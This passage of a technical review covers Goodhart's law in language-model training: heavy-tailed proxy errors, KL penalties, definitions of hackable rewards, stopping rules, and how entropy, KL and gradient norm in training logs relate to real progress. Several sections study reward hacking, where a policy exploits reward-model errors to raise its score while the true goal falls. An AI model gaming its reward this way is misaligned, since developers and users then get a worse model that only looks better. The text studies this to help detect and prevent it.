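Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions. When a fabricated proof looks convincing, the fabrication both lowers its goal value and inflates its reward, so the error is not independent of the goal. In an example from El-Mhamdi and Hoang, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, but its upper tail is thickest where the goal value is lowest. As selection tightens, the average goal value falls without limit.

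They also simulate a recommendation system whose users gradually come to like whatever it has shown them. The proxy underestimates this effect. Across 100,000 settings of the system, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the best proxy value had a goal value of 986, while the best setting for the goal reached 56,539. The simulation is very simple, and they don't present it as evidence about real systems, but it shows that a proxy can correlate strongly with the goal overall and still select a setting that does very badly on the goal.

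Dependence isn't always harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let G and ξ be jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c. For large thresholds m,

average of G among candidates with M > m ≈ m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the average goal value is 0.8m if the error is independent. It drops to 0.71m if c = 0.25 and rises to m if c = −0.25. In all three cases this average rises without limit as m increases, even though the correlation in the top slice goes to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the *benign* Goodhart's law. They assume that the goal varies more than the error, which guarantees that a + c is positive. Since a + c is the covariance of M and G, the result holds for any jointly normal proxy that was positively correlated with the goal before selection.

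Their heavy-tailed example is much worse. The goal value averages 1 and can't fall below 0, and large errors occur mainly when it is close to 0. Among candidates above a threshold m, the average goal value is roughly 1/m^(b−1), where a larger b now means a lighter tail. At m = 10, it is 0.01 for b = 3 and 0.0001 for b = 5. The lighter tail lowers the average more because a very large error is then possible only for candidates whose goal value is almost zero. A light tail alone therefore doesn't protect against this loss when error and goal are linked.

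Majka and El-Mhamdi use "strong" only when the goal falls to its minimum. By that definition, the power-law case in which the goal returns to its average is weak, although El-Mhamdi and Hoang call it strong.

### What a KL penalty can and cannot prevent

Developers also hope that a KL penalty on the reward will limit how much a policy can exploit the reward's errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty fails to do this if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential. Some policies can then have an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

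The proof constructs such a policy. Suppose that under the reference model an answer's error exceeds x with probability x⁻³. The new policy gives answers with errors above t a total probability of 10/t, and otherwise behaves like the reference model. This adds at least about 10 to the average reward. If p is the new probability of these answers and q the old one, the KL divergence is about p ln(p/q). For t = 1,000 it is 0.16 nats, and for t = 1,000,000 it is only 0.0003 nats. At the higher threshold, the policy produces these answers less often, but each one adds more reward. With an exponential tail, where the probability is e⁻ˣ, the same construction gives a KL divergence of about 10 nats at either threshold, because the extreme answers are much rarer under the reference model.

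If the goal is light-tailed, a KL divergence near zero also means that the goal's average can hardly change. The reward can therefore grow without limit while the model gets no better than the reference, an outcome Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. But they also prove that when goal and error are independent and light-tailed, and the goal has no upper limit, the best policy under the penalty reaches arbitrarily high goal values as the penalty weakens.

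These theorems prove that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL will more likely grow together under an ordinary KL penalty. They are more worried about training that holds KL at a fixed target, where they expect a policy to gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its answers. A bounded reward, such as a pass/fail score, rules out the catastrophic case but not ordinary reward hacking.

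Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of the reward distributions for two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model and Starling 7B-alpha. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked approximately normal except for Starling's on random tokens, where one outlier left the result ambiguous. They then searched directly for inputs with high reward. The best input they found was a very poor exploit, since a policy that used it 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 in reward for about 13 nats of KL divergence.

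This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from only two small models. A sample of 16,000 texts gives little information about answers rarer than one in 16,000, which training can make common. Only the reward was measured, not the error. Light-tailed rewards make light-tailed errors likely, but they don't show that the errors are independent of the goal. Kwa and colleagues think independence probably fails in practice.

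### Proxies that cannot be hacked

One might try to avoid the problem by finding a proxy that never conflicts with the goal. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a precise definition. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the average total rewards that a policy π earns under two reward functions. The pair is *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ with

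J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two rewards are hackable if switching from one policy to another can improve one reward while worsening the other. Otherwise, they are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. Suppose the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot cleans each room either fully or not at all, the proxy and the true value are an unhackable pair, because no improvement in the proxy can lower the true value. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner.

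The safe proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. Cleaning the kitchen for certain and the attic half the time earns 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the two policies in the wrong order. Skalse and colleagues prove that, on the set of all policies, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same value. The result still holds when the set includes only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies.

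For a finite set of policies, such as 20 saved checkpoints, a theorem shows that useful unhackable proxies exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in this theorem. The corrected condition requires the policies to differ in more than one direction when each is described by how often it takes each action in each state. With only two policies, for instance, a proxy that distinguishes them must rank them either as the true reward does or in the opposite order. The theorem shows only that a suitable proxy exists, and finding it may require knowing the true ranking.

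A language model falls between these cases. Its parameters vary continuously, but there are far fewer of them than there are combinations of text and next token, so one network can represent only a small part of the set of all possible policies. The impossibility theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply to it, and Skalse and colleagues only partly settle the question for such restricted sets.

Their definition is also very strict, and they acknowledge that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking." A proxy is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, even if training would never visit either. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the related point that hackability doesn't tell us whether the policy that training produces is good or bad. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out a later definition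 by Laidlaw and colleagues that addresses this and is closer to what a developer wants to know before training. It requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, and it counts a case as hacking only when the policy that maximises the proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy.

### When to stop

If the goal rises before it falls, one can try to stop before the fall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses geometry to derive a rule for when to stop. It describes a policy by a list of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counted less. The average reward is the dot product of this list with the list of rewards, so each reward function corresponds to a fixed direction. The lists for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces.

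Training on the proxy first moves in the proxy's direction. This also raises the true reward if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°. When the path reaches a face of the solid, it has to slide along that face, and the true reward may then fall.

Suppose we know only that the true reward is within an angle θ of the proxy. If the path makes an angle φ with the proxy, then in the worst case it makes an angle φ + θ with the true reward, which falls if φ + θ is more than 90°. This is the same as cos φ < sin θ. The quantity cos φ is the proxy's gain per unit of distance, if the proxy has length 1. So the rule is to stop when

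gain in proxy / distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy

With θ = 30°, sin θ is 0.5. A face at 45° to the proxy gives a gain of 0.71 per unit of distance, which is above 0.5, so it is safe to continue. A face at 70° gives only 0.34, so training should stop. Karwowski and colleagues prove that if the gain per unit of distance only falls during training, this stopping point has the highest worst-case true reward of any point along the path.

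They tested the rule on small grids, trees and random environments in which they could calculate everything. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments, and the rule prevented every such fall. But stopping early also reduced the reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the environment. In the experiments without a fall, it could only reduce the reward.

The rule is hard to apply to a language model because it requires a value for θ and an estimate of how often the policy takes each action in each state. If θ is too small, the guarantee no longer holds. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that a strong Goodhart effect is the plausible default under heavy optimisation. The first claim is reasonable wherever θ and the tails are unknown. The second is less certain because it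 assumes that the conditions for a good outcome are narrow, whereas any positively correlated proxy is benign in the jointly normal case, and the only measured tails discussed here looked light. Settling the question would require the joint distribution of goal and error in a real system.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by limiting how much information the proxy carries about the true reward. Unless that amount is astronomical, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the proxy causes a catastrophe. But the paper also proves that a proxy carrying little information can improve on present performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

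### Is there a single goal?

All these results assume that the goal has a definite value. Those that use correlations or tails also require the goal to be measured on a numerical scale, and the choice of scale matters. For example, taking the logarithm of a heavy-tailed goal can make it light-tailed without changing which candidate is better. If people can agree only on which of two answers is better, the correlation ρ has no definite value.

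In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth asks how much of the argument still holds without such a scale. The paper examines a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) in which the goal depends on several features, the proxy counts only some of them, and improving any feature uses up limited resources. In this model, maximising the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible value.

Suppose x is how reliably a model's code passes tests and y is how readable the code is. The true value is x + y, neither x nor y can be negative, and resources limit the model to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. A model at (3, 3) has a value of 6. Maximising x alone moves it to about (4.25, 0), which lowers its value to about 4.25. A model that started at (2, 2) would end up at the same point, but its value would rise slightly, from 4 to about 4.25. Whether optimising a proxy does harm therefore depends on the starting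 point as well as on the proxy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition for harm requires a numerical scale and rules out any goal with a limit to how bad things can get. Neth's weaker condition, Actual Balance, holds if some feature the proxy leaves out is now above its minimum, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then eventually makes things worse than they are now. The condition requires only a ranking of states, which can be incomplete. So people who disagree about how much readability is worth can still accept the conclusion, provided they agree that completely unreadable code would be worse than what they have.

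Because these assumptions are weak, the result applies only in the long run and doesn't show when the harm begins. Neth's most practical remedy is to stop when things start getting worse, which requires knowing whether progress on the goal is improving or declining, and a held-out check could show this.

### Is training a kind of selection?

Choosing the best of 1,000 answers can't make any answer more than 1,000 times as probable as it was before. Gradient training has no such limit, and over many steps it can make an answer common even if the original model would almost never have given it. The best-of-1,000 calculation therefore works well for choosing among checkpoints or sampled answers, but it may understate the effects of long training.

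Training can also exploit a proxy less than selection does, because it changes a policy gradually and may never reach a strange answer with an enormous reward. Maier and colleagues list three reasons why a trained model doesn't fully maximise its objective: the network can't represent every function, the training data are a finite sample, and the algorithm stops before reaching the best parameters. These shortfalls may keep a model away from the worst exploits, but they can also move it away from the goal for reasons unrelated to the proxy.

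Kwa and colleagues find that the tails of the error distribution matter both when they keep only answers that score above a threshold and when they optimise with a KL penalty. In both settings, sufficiently heavy-tailed errors can leave performance on the goal no better than it was at the start, while independent light-tailed errors allow it to keep rising.

The correlation ρ is harder to carry over because it is specific to a population of candidates. El-Mhamdi and Hoang allow that population to be, for instance, networks after 100,000 training steps. A correlation measured on the reference model's answers needs to be measured again after long training, because the model then writes different answers.

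## What records of training runs show about gradient norm, entropy and KL

In one small set of training runs, KL divergence and gradient norm were enough to distinguish a model that was learning from one that had stalled. Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, applied reinforcement learning to a looped language model with 1.4 billion parameters, which passes each token through the same block of layers four times instead of through a taller stack of different layers. One run used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and another used MATH, a set of harder competition problems. Both lasted 140 steps.

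| | GSM8K run | MATH run |
|---|---|---|
| Score before and after | 35.3 → 47.3 | 55.7 → 55.2 |
| KL, first and last 20 steps | 0.013 → 0.084 | below 0.001 → 0.003 |
| Gradient norm, first and last 20 steps | 0.58 → 0.64 | 0.12 → 0.11 |
| Attempts solved early in training | about 30% | about 77% |

Marchenko and colleagues recommend the two numbers as an easy early check, because the runs already differed on them before anyone tested the models on a benchmark. In four more runs with a learning rate ten times smaller, KL was still around 0.0002 after 94 to 421 steps. Of the six runs, only the one on GSM8K clearly improved.

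These numbers showed whether training was changing the policy at all. A policy with a KL of exactly zero is identical to the reference model, so it can't score any better. The limit a small KL puts on any change in score depends on how the KL is computed. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any outcome can change by at most √(KL/2). If 0.003 nats is the divergence over a whole answer, accuracy on the training problems can have changed by at most 4 percentage points. If it is an average per token, a 300-token answer has a divergence of about 0.9 nats, and accuracy could have changed by as much as 67 points.

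A high KL is not evidence of improvement, because a policy can move far from the starting model while getting worse. In a later run by the same group, the average answer grew from about 500 tokens to 6,500, three quarters of the answers hit the length limit, and the average reward fell from 0.69 to 0.23. KL, like any measure of distance from the starting model, should rise in a run like that.

Marchenko and colleagues think the MATH run stalled because the model could already solve most of the problems, and it learns nothing from a group of attempts that all succeed. This is plausible, but the average solve rate doesn't establish it. If the model had a 77% chance of solving each problem, all eight attempts in a group would succeed only 12% of the time. The explanation works if the model nearly always solved some problems and nearly always failed the others. Counting the groups in which all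 attempts succeeded or all failed would test this.

### Does a model trade entropy for accuracy?

Researchers have studied entropy much more than KL, and they disagree about what it indicates. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 open models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming. Without measures to maintain it, entropy dropped sharply at the start of every run and kept falling towards zero, a pattern known as *entropy collapse*. Accuracy on separate test questions rose quickly and then levelled off. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps, rising to 94% and 93% by step 800.

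Cui and colleagues fitted this relationship with a simple formula:

R = −a·e^H + b

Here R is accuracy, H is the average entropy per token, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and dataset. With a = 0.15 and b = 0.60, for example, accuracy is 35% at an entropy of 0.5, 43% at 0.1 and 45% at zero. The last figure, b − a, is the highest accuracy the formula allows.

Using the formula and only the first 36 steps of runs with Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about 1 percentage point. Three different training algorithms gave the same curve for Qwen2.5-7B.

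However, the formula will fit almost any two quantities that change quickly at first and slowly later, because e^H is close to a straight line over the relevant range. Many quantities in a training run change this way, so a good fit doesn't show that the model "trades" entropy for accuracy, as Cui and colleagues put it. They also acknowledge that other researchers saw different entropy patterns with other models and data, and they don't claim that the relationship is universal.

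### How one update changes entropy

Cui and colleagues also derived a formula for what a single training step does to entropy. In its simplest form, which applies to a method called natural policy gradient, it is

H_new − H_old ≈ −η · Cov(log π(a), A(a))

where a is a possible next token, π(a) is its probability, A(a) is its advantage and η is the step size. The covariance is positive when likely tokens tend to have high advantages. Entropy then falls, because training makes the likely tokens even likelier.

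Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2, and only the first leads to a correct answer. The average reward is 0.8, so the advantages are 0.2 and −0.8 (without dividing by the standard deviation). The covariance is

0.8 × ln 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 × (−0.8) ≈ 0.22

With η = 0.1, entropy falls by about 0.022 nats, from 0.500 to 0.478. If only the second token leads to a correct answer, the covariance is −0.22 and entropy rises by about 0.022 nats. For the ordinary policy gradient, π(a)A(a) replaces A(a), so rare tokens have less effect.

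In a run with Qwen2.5-7B, the measured covariance followed the fall in entropy closely and stayed positive throughout. It was higher for easy prompts, on which the model's confident answers are usually right. This suggests that much of the fall in entropy is a normal part of learning for a model that starts out with good guesses.

The derivation assumes that the model has a separate parameter for every token in every context, but real models share parameters. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) derives a version that allows for sharing. It reduces to a covariance like the one above only if the gradients for different tokens don't overlap.

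The formula suggested two remedies. Clip-Cov excludes a few high-covariance tokens from the update, and KL-Cov penalises changes to the tokens with the highest covariance. verl's *Recipe* (2025), part of a training library's documentation, reports that entropy was over ten times higher with KL-Cov than with plain GRPO once GRPO's entropy had levelled off. Average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter one. The ceiling in the fitted formula therefore applies to a particular way of training, and a different method can exceed it.

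Higher entropy does not necessarily cause higher accuracy. The standard way to raise entropy is to add a bonus for it to the objective, and *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) reports that this gives language models no notable gains. Which tokens an update changes seems to matter more than the average entropy.

### Rewards decided by a coin flip

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found a case in which the covariance formula fails. They trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards of 0 or 1 chosen at random. Because these rewards are unrelated to how probable an answer was, the covariance averages zero and the formula predicts constant entropy. Instead, entropy fell steadily with the standard cap on probability ratios, which applied to no more than 0.2% of tokens, and rose without it.

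The cap lowers entropy because it restricts rare tokens more than common ones. With an upper limit of 1.2 on the ratio, a token with a probability of 0.01 is not pushed any higher once it reaches 0.012, while a token at 0.9 never reaches the limit because its probability can't exceed 1. The lower limit has the opposite effect. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) confirms this for real rewards in mathematics, where removing the upper limit raised entropy and removing the lower one reduced it.

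The formula also keeps only the largest term, and when that term is zero, the smaller ones it leaves out determine the result. Chen and colleagues show that, for a choice between two options without clipping, random rewards tend to lower entropy if the likelier option has a probability below about 82% and to raise it otherwise. Entropy rose in their unclipped runs, which fits this result because a trained model often gives one next token a very high probability.

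Lower entropy did not by itself improve performance. On MATH500, a benchmark of 500 problems, accuracy often improved in the runs without the cap, where entropy rose, and sometimes declined in the runs with it. Chen and colleagues then switched to harder training problems from past papers of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Over 20 passes through the data, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fluctuated with little overall gain. Two stronger models, R1-Distill-Llama-8B and QwQ-32B, improved steadily in the early passes. Chen and colleagues argue that concentrating probability on a model's likeliest answers helps when those answers are already right and entrenches mistakes when they are wrong.

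Researchers dispute whether random rewards can improve a model. Some attribute the gains to Qwen models having already seen the test problems, or to flaws in the evaluation. Chen and colleagues reply that a Llama model improved too, but the models it derives from also show signs of having seen MATH500. The dispute affects the accuracy figures more than the entropy result, which doesn't depend on what the model has memorised.

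### Too little entropy, and too much

Low entropy is most clearly harmful when a model still has something new to learn. Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen-3-8B first on competition mathematics and then on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated phone and web apps, and also in the reverse order. GRPO typically removed nearly 90% of a model's entropy. Models trained with GRPO in the first stage learned much less in the second than models trained with methods that preserve entropy. These results are averages over three random seeds.

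They also found that a model's entropy throughout training predicted its test accuracy better than its final entropy did. Runs that differed only in the last few steps performed about equally well. The link was weaker for mathematics than for AppWorld, perhaps because Qwen-3 had already trained heavily on similar mathematics problems and had less left to discover.

Low entropy can also be harmless. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares several training methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early on, but its models still solved 61% and 71% of MATH500. The best 7-billion-parameter model solved 77.2%. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of reinforcement learning runs, describes low entropy in some runs as "productive sharpening" and recommends reading entropy together with validation scores.

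The evidence that high entropy does harm is weaker. Petrenko and colleagues saw entropy rise out of control in some runs with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that lets a token's probability rise by up to 28% per update but fall by only 20%. In one family of runs in *What Broke & Why*, entropy stayed high while accuracy zigzagged. Neither case shows that high entropy caused harm, since nobody raised entropy while keeping everything else the same.

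Methods that preserve entropy don't guarantee a stable run either. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* includes a Clip-Cov run in which accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. The answers grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required box dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. Once almost every attempt failed, the model had almost nothing to learn from. The problem was easier to identify from the share of boxed answers, a simple statistic, than it could be from average entropy.

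### Rounding errors and rewording

Entropy also depends on software details unrelated to the task. Many training systems store log-probabilities in BF16, a 16-bit number format with coarse rounding. Errors of +0.03 and −0.03 in a log-probability cancel out, but the corresponding errors in the ratio don't, because e^0.03 and e^−0.03 average slightly more than 1. Petrenko and colleagues prove that rounding biases the ratio upwards, and they measured that tokens hit the upper limit more often and the lower limit less often as a result. Both effects reduce entropy.

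When they computed the ratio at full precision and trained in FP16, a 16-bit format with finer rounding, entropy in a DAPO run on AppWorld rose rapidly instead of collapsing. They suggest that some collapses in earlier papers were partly artefacts of rounding. This makes published entropy curves harder to compare, because two groups can use the same algorithm, model and data and still get opposite trends. Their best AppWorld score came from RLOO, a simpler method with no explicit entropy control, after they switched to FP16.

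Even an accurate entropy figure measures uncertainty about tokens, not diversity of ideas. Suppose a model always solves a problem the same way but makes ten independent 50:50 choices between synonyms. It can write 1,024 equally likely answers, which gives 10 bits of entropy over the answer. Another model chooses between algebra and geometry with equal probability and then writes a fixed solution of that kind, so it has only 1 bit. The second model explores more in the sense that matters for reinforcement learning. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) treats semantic and token entropy as separate quantities for this reason.

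A more direct measure of useful diversity is the number of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, the 7-billion-parameter model with the best single-attempt accuracy on MATH500 solved 92.6% of the problems within 64 attempts. Two others had lower single-attempt accuracy but solved more within 64 attempts, 94.8% and 94.0%. Ranking the models by entropy gave a different order from ranking them by either single-attempt or 64-attempt results.

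### When entropy becomes the objective

Some researchers have trained models to optimise only entropy, and both minimising and maximising it have reportedly improved performance. Chen and colleagues cite work by Agarwal and others that minimised entropy without telling the model which answers were correct and still reported substantial gains. Wang's *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* examines the opposite case. An earlier study had found that a loss term encouraging high entropy, with no reward for correct answers, raised the MATH500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by 27.4%.

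If raising a number and lowering it both improve the score, the score probably doesn't depend on that number. Petrenko and colleagues attribute the gains from minimising entropy to sharpening. If the right answer is already the model's most likely answer, making the model more confident makes it give that answer more often. This improves accuracy on a single attempt but reduces the number of problems the model can solve in many attempts. Sharpening doesn't explain the gain from maximising entropy. Both kinds of training may change something simpler, such as whether the model puts its answer in the expected format. Counting correctly formatted answers separately would test this.

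Optimisation pressure also makes the entropy curve less informative. Petrenko and colleagues use automatic controllers that compare entropy with its starting value after every iteration and adjust training to bring it back. Their controlled runs scored higher than the corresponding uncontrolled runs, so the control seems to have helped. But a flat entropy curve in such a run shows mainly that the controller is working, so finding out whether the model is still producing new solutions requires looking at the solutions themselves.

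### What gradient norm indicates

Large spikes in gradient norm sometimes accompany a real failure. When Chen and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Llama-8B on random rewards without the cap on probability ratios, its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps. Around step 150, the gradients exploded and accuracy dropped sharply.

In other cases the spikes seem to matter less. Marchenko and colleagues trained their looped model with and without a final normalisation layer, which rescales the activations just before the model predicts a token. They counted sudden jumps in the loss over the first 25,000 steps and compared the loss after 19,000 steps.

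| Normalisation inside the block | Final layer | Loss spikes | Largest gradient norm | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-norm | yes | 0 | 42 | 1.98 |
| Ouro-norm | no | 5 | 1,700 | 2.11 |
| Pre-norm | yes, without a learned scale | 0 | 28 | 2.07 |
| Pre-norm | no | 11 | 52 million | 2.11 |
| Magic-norm | yes, without a learned scale | 0 | 30 | 2.04 |
| Magic-norm | no | 10 | 1.3 million | 2.07 |

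Removing the final layer caused spikes in gradient norm in all three designs and made the loss slightly worse, but the size of the largest spike was a poor predictor of how much worse. A run whose gradient norm reached 52 million ended with the same loss as one that peaked at 1,700, and a run with ten spikes matched the loss of one with none. In these runs, training scaled down any gradient with a norm above 1, which probably limited the damage from each spike.

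The same experiments included a much worse failure that the total norm would not reveal. When Marchenko and colleagues applied normalisation after adding each layer's output to its input, the loss stuck at about 7.4. The gradients in the first 23 layers were 5 to 16 orders of magnitude smaller than in the last one, so the 24-layer block was learning almost as if it had a single layer. The last layer's gradient made up practically all of the total norm, which could therefore look normal. The researchers found the problem by logging each layer's gradient norm separately.

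Gradient norm can also rise late in a healthy run. Aaron Defazio's 2025 note *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* traces this to an interaction between normalisation, the learning rate and weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Gradient updates lengthen the weights of a normalised layer, and weight decay shortens them. For plain gradient descent, the two effects balance when

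gradient norm / weight norm = √(2 × weight decay / learning rate)

Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which raises this ratio. A tenfold reduction eventually roughly triples the ratio, even if nothing is wrong with the data or the model. Defazio proposes reducing weight decay along with the learning rate, which removes the rise and slightly lowers the loss.

A falling gradient norm is just as ambiguous. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites a result that, without entropy control, a policy's entropy limits the size of its gradient. For example, when a policy chooses between two tokens with probabilities p and 1 − p, the average gradient is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. So when entropy and gradient norm fall together, they often reflect the same change,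 and a team shouldn't count them as independent evidence.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) provide a useful test of what a well-behaved gradient norm can rule out. They trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion parameters, to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. They compared three rewards, with three random seeds each. One reward gave credit only for an exact match with the reference answer, and the other two also gave partial credit for overlapping words. By step 180, the models trained on exact matches answered 27.1% of test questions correctly on average, compared with 30.5% and 30.7% for the other two rewards and 9.2% for the untrained model.

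The gradient norm stayed bounded in all nine runs, so instability can't explain why the exact-match reward did worse. The norm was lowest for that reward at every seed, which fits the idea that most groups of attempts contained no exact match, so the model learned nothing from them. Jayadas and colleagues didn't log how much rewards varied within groups, so they present this explanation only as a hypothesis.

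Entropy separated the rewards less consistently. It ended near its starting value at two of the three seeds with the exact-match reward, but declined in five of the six runs with partial credit. Within the first 180 steps, the gap appeared at only one seed. High entropy accompanied slow learning here, whereas work on entropy collapse would lead one to expect the opposite. The most informative difference was in behaviour. On questions that need several searches, 22.8% of attempts by the exact-match models ended without a usable answer, compared with 12.7% and 5.0% for the others. When the exact-match models did finish with the most productive number of searches, their answers were slightly better than the other models' answers.

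### Logged numbers for interpretability tools

People also choose interpretability tools by numbers from the training log. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as a combination of a few learned features, in the hope that each feature matches a recognisable concept. The standard numbers are how many features it uses at once and how accurately it reconstructs the activations. Both are easy to compute, but neither measures whether the features are useful.

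*SAEBench*, a 2025 test suite by Karvonen and colleagues, compares more than 200 sparse autoencoders on eight measures, including how well they separate different concepts and whether they help remove specific knowledge from a model. Better scores on standard metrics did not reliably improve results on the practical tasks. The Matryoshka autoencoder scored slightly worse on the standard metrics but was much better at separating concepts, and its advantage grew with the autoencoder's size. A team choosing an autoencoder only by the standard metrics in its log would have rejected it.

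### Causes and missing runs

When entropy falls as accuracy rises, you can't tell from a log whether the fall limits further learning, is a by-product of learning, or depends, like accuracy, on the learning rate and the difficulty of the problems. The GSM8K and MATH runs by Marchenko and colleagues differed in their starting model and training problems as well as in KL. In another comparison, they stopped training from adjusting how many times the model loops, and its MATH500 score after 140 steps was 74.6, compared with 41.8 in the run where training could adjust it. But they had also changed six other settings, so, as they say, the result doesn't isolate the effect of this one.

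Deliberately changing entropy helps test whether it affects performance, but it is hard to change entropy alone. Clip-Cov raises entropy by excluding some tokens, chosen by covariance, from the gradient update, so either the higher entropy or the choice of tokens could explain its gains. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) uses a control that excludes the same proportion of tokens but picks them at random from those with positive advantages. If the control did as well as Clip-Cov, choosing tokens by covariance would be unnecessary.

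Small numbers of runs also make coincidences likely. If one run out of six succeeds, an unrelated quantity has a one in six chance of being highest in that run. With ten independent quantities in the log, there is an 84% chance that at least one will be highest in the successful run. A link between KL and success is less likely than most to be a coincidence, because mathematically a policy that hasn't changed can't have improved. No comparable argument shows that a particular level of entropy or gradient norm is good or bad.

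Unpublished runs may be the largest problem. Suppose 20 out of 100 runs have a large gradient spike, and half of those 20 later fail. If researchers write up only the failures, every published spike will come before a failure. Teams also stop runs that look bad, so they never learn whether those runs would have recovered.

In the first phase of training, Marchenko and colleagues had three runs in which the model learned within a few hundred steps to stop after one pass through its layers, which defeats the purpose of looping. Two of the runs recovered by about step 1,000, and the third was still stuck when they ended it at step 2,267. If they had abandoned all three at step 500, they would have concluded that the failure was permanent. At step 2,000 the loss was 2.38 in the stuck run and 2.36 and 2.39 in the other two, so they could tell the runs apart only by measuring directly how often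 the model stopped early.

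## Experiments in which the goal can be measured

Training logs rarely include a measure of the goal, so a rising reward may or may not mean a better model. To find out, researchers train the model on one measure, the proxy, and keep a second, more trustworthy measure out of training to stand in for the goal. They then plot both as optimisation proceeds. If the second measure rises and then falls while the proxy keeps rising, the proxy was a useful guide until the model was optimised too far. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

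### A reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model as the second measure instead of human judges, because small differences in quality take many human comparisons to detect. This "gold model" had 6 billion parameters and was trained on human preferences, and the researchers treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels to serve as the proxies.

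They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted it well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

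R is the average gold score, set to zero for the starting model, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from that model. The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. A larger α means faster gains, and a larger β means an earlier peak.

If α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, then R = d − 0.25d². The gold score peaks at d = 2 and returns to zero at d = 4. The KL divergence of best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so we can convert distances into numbers of samples.

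| Samples | KL (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

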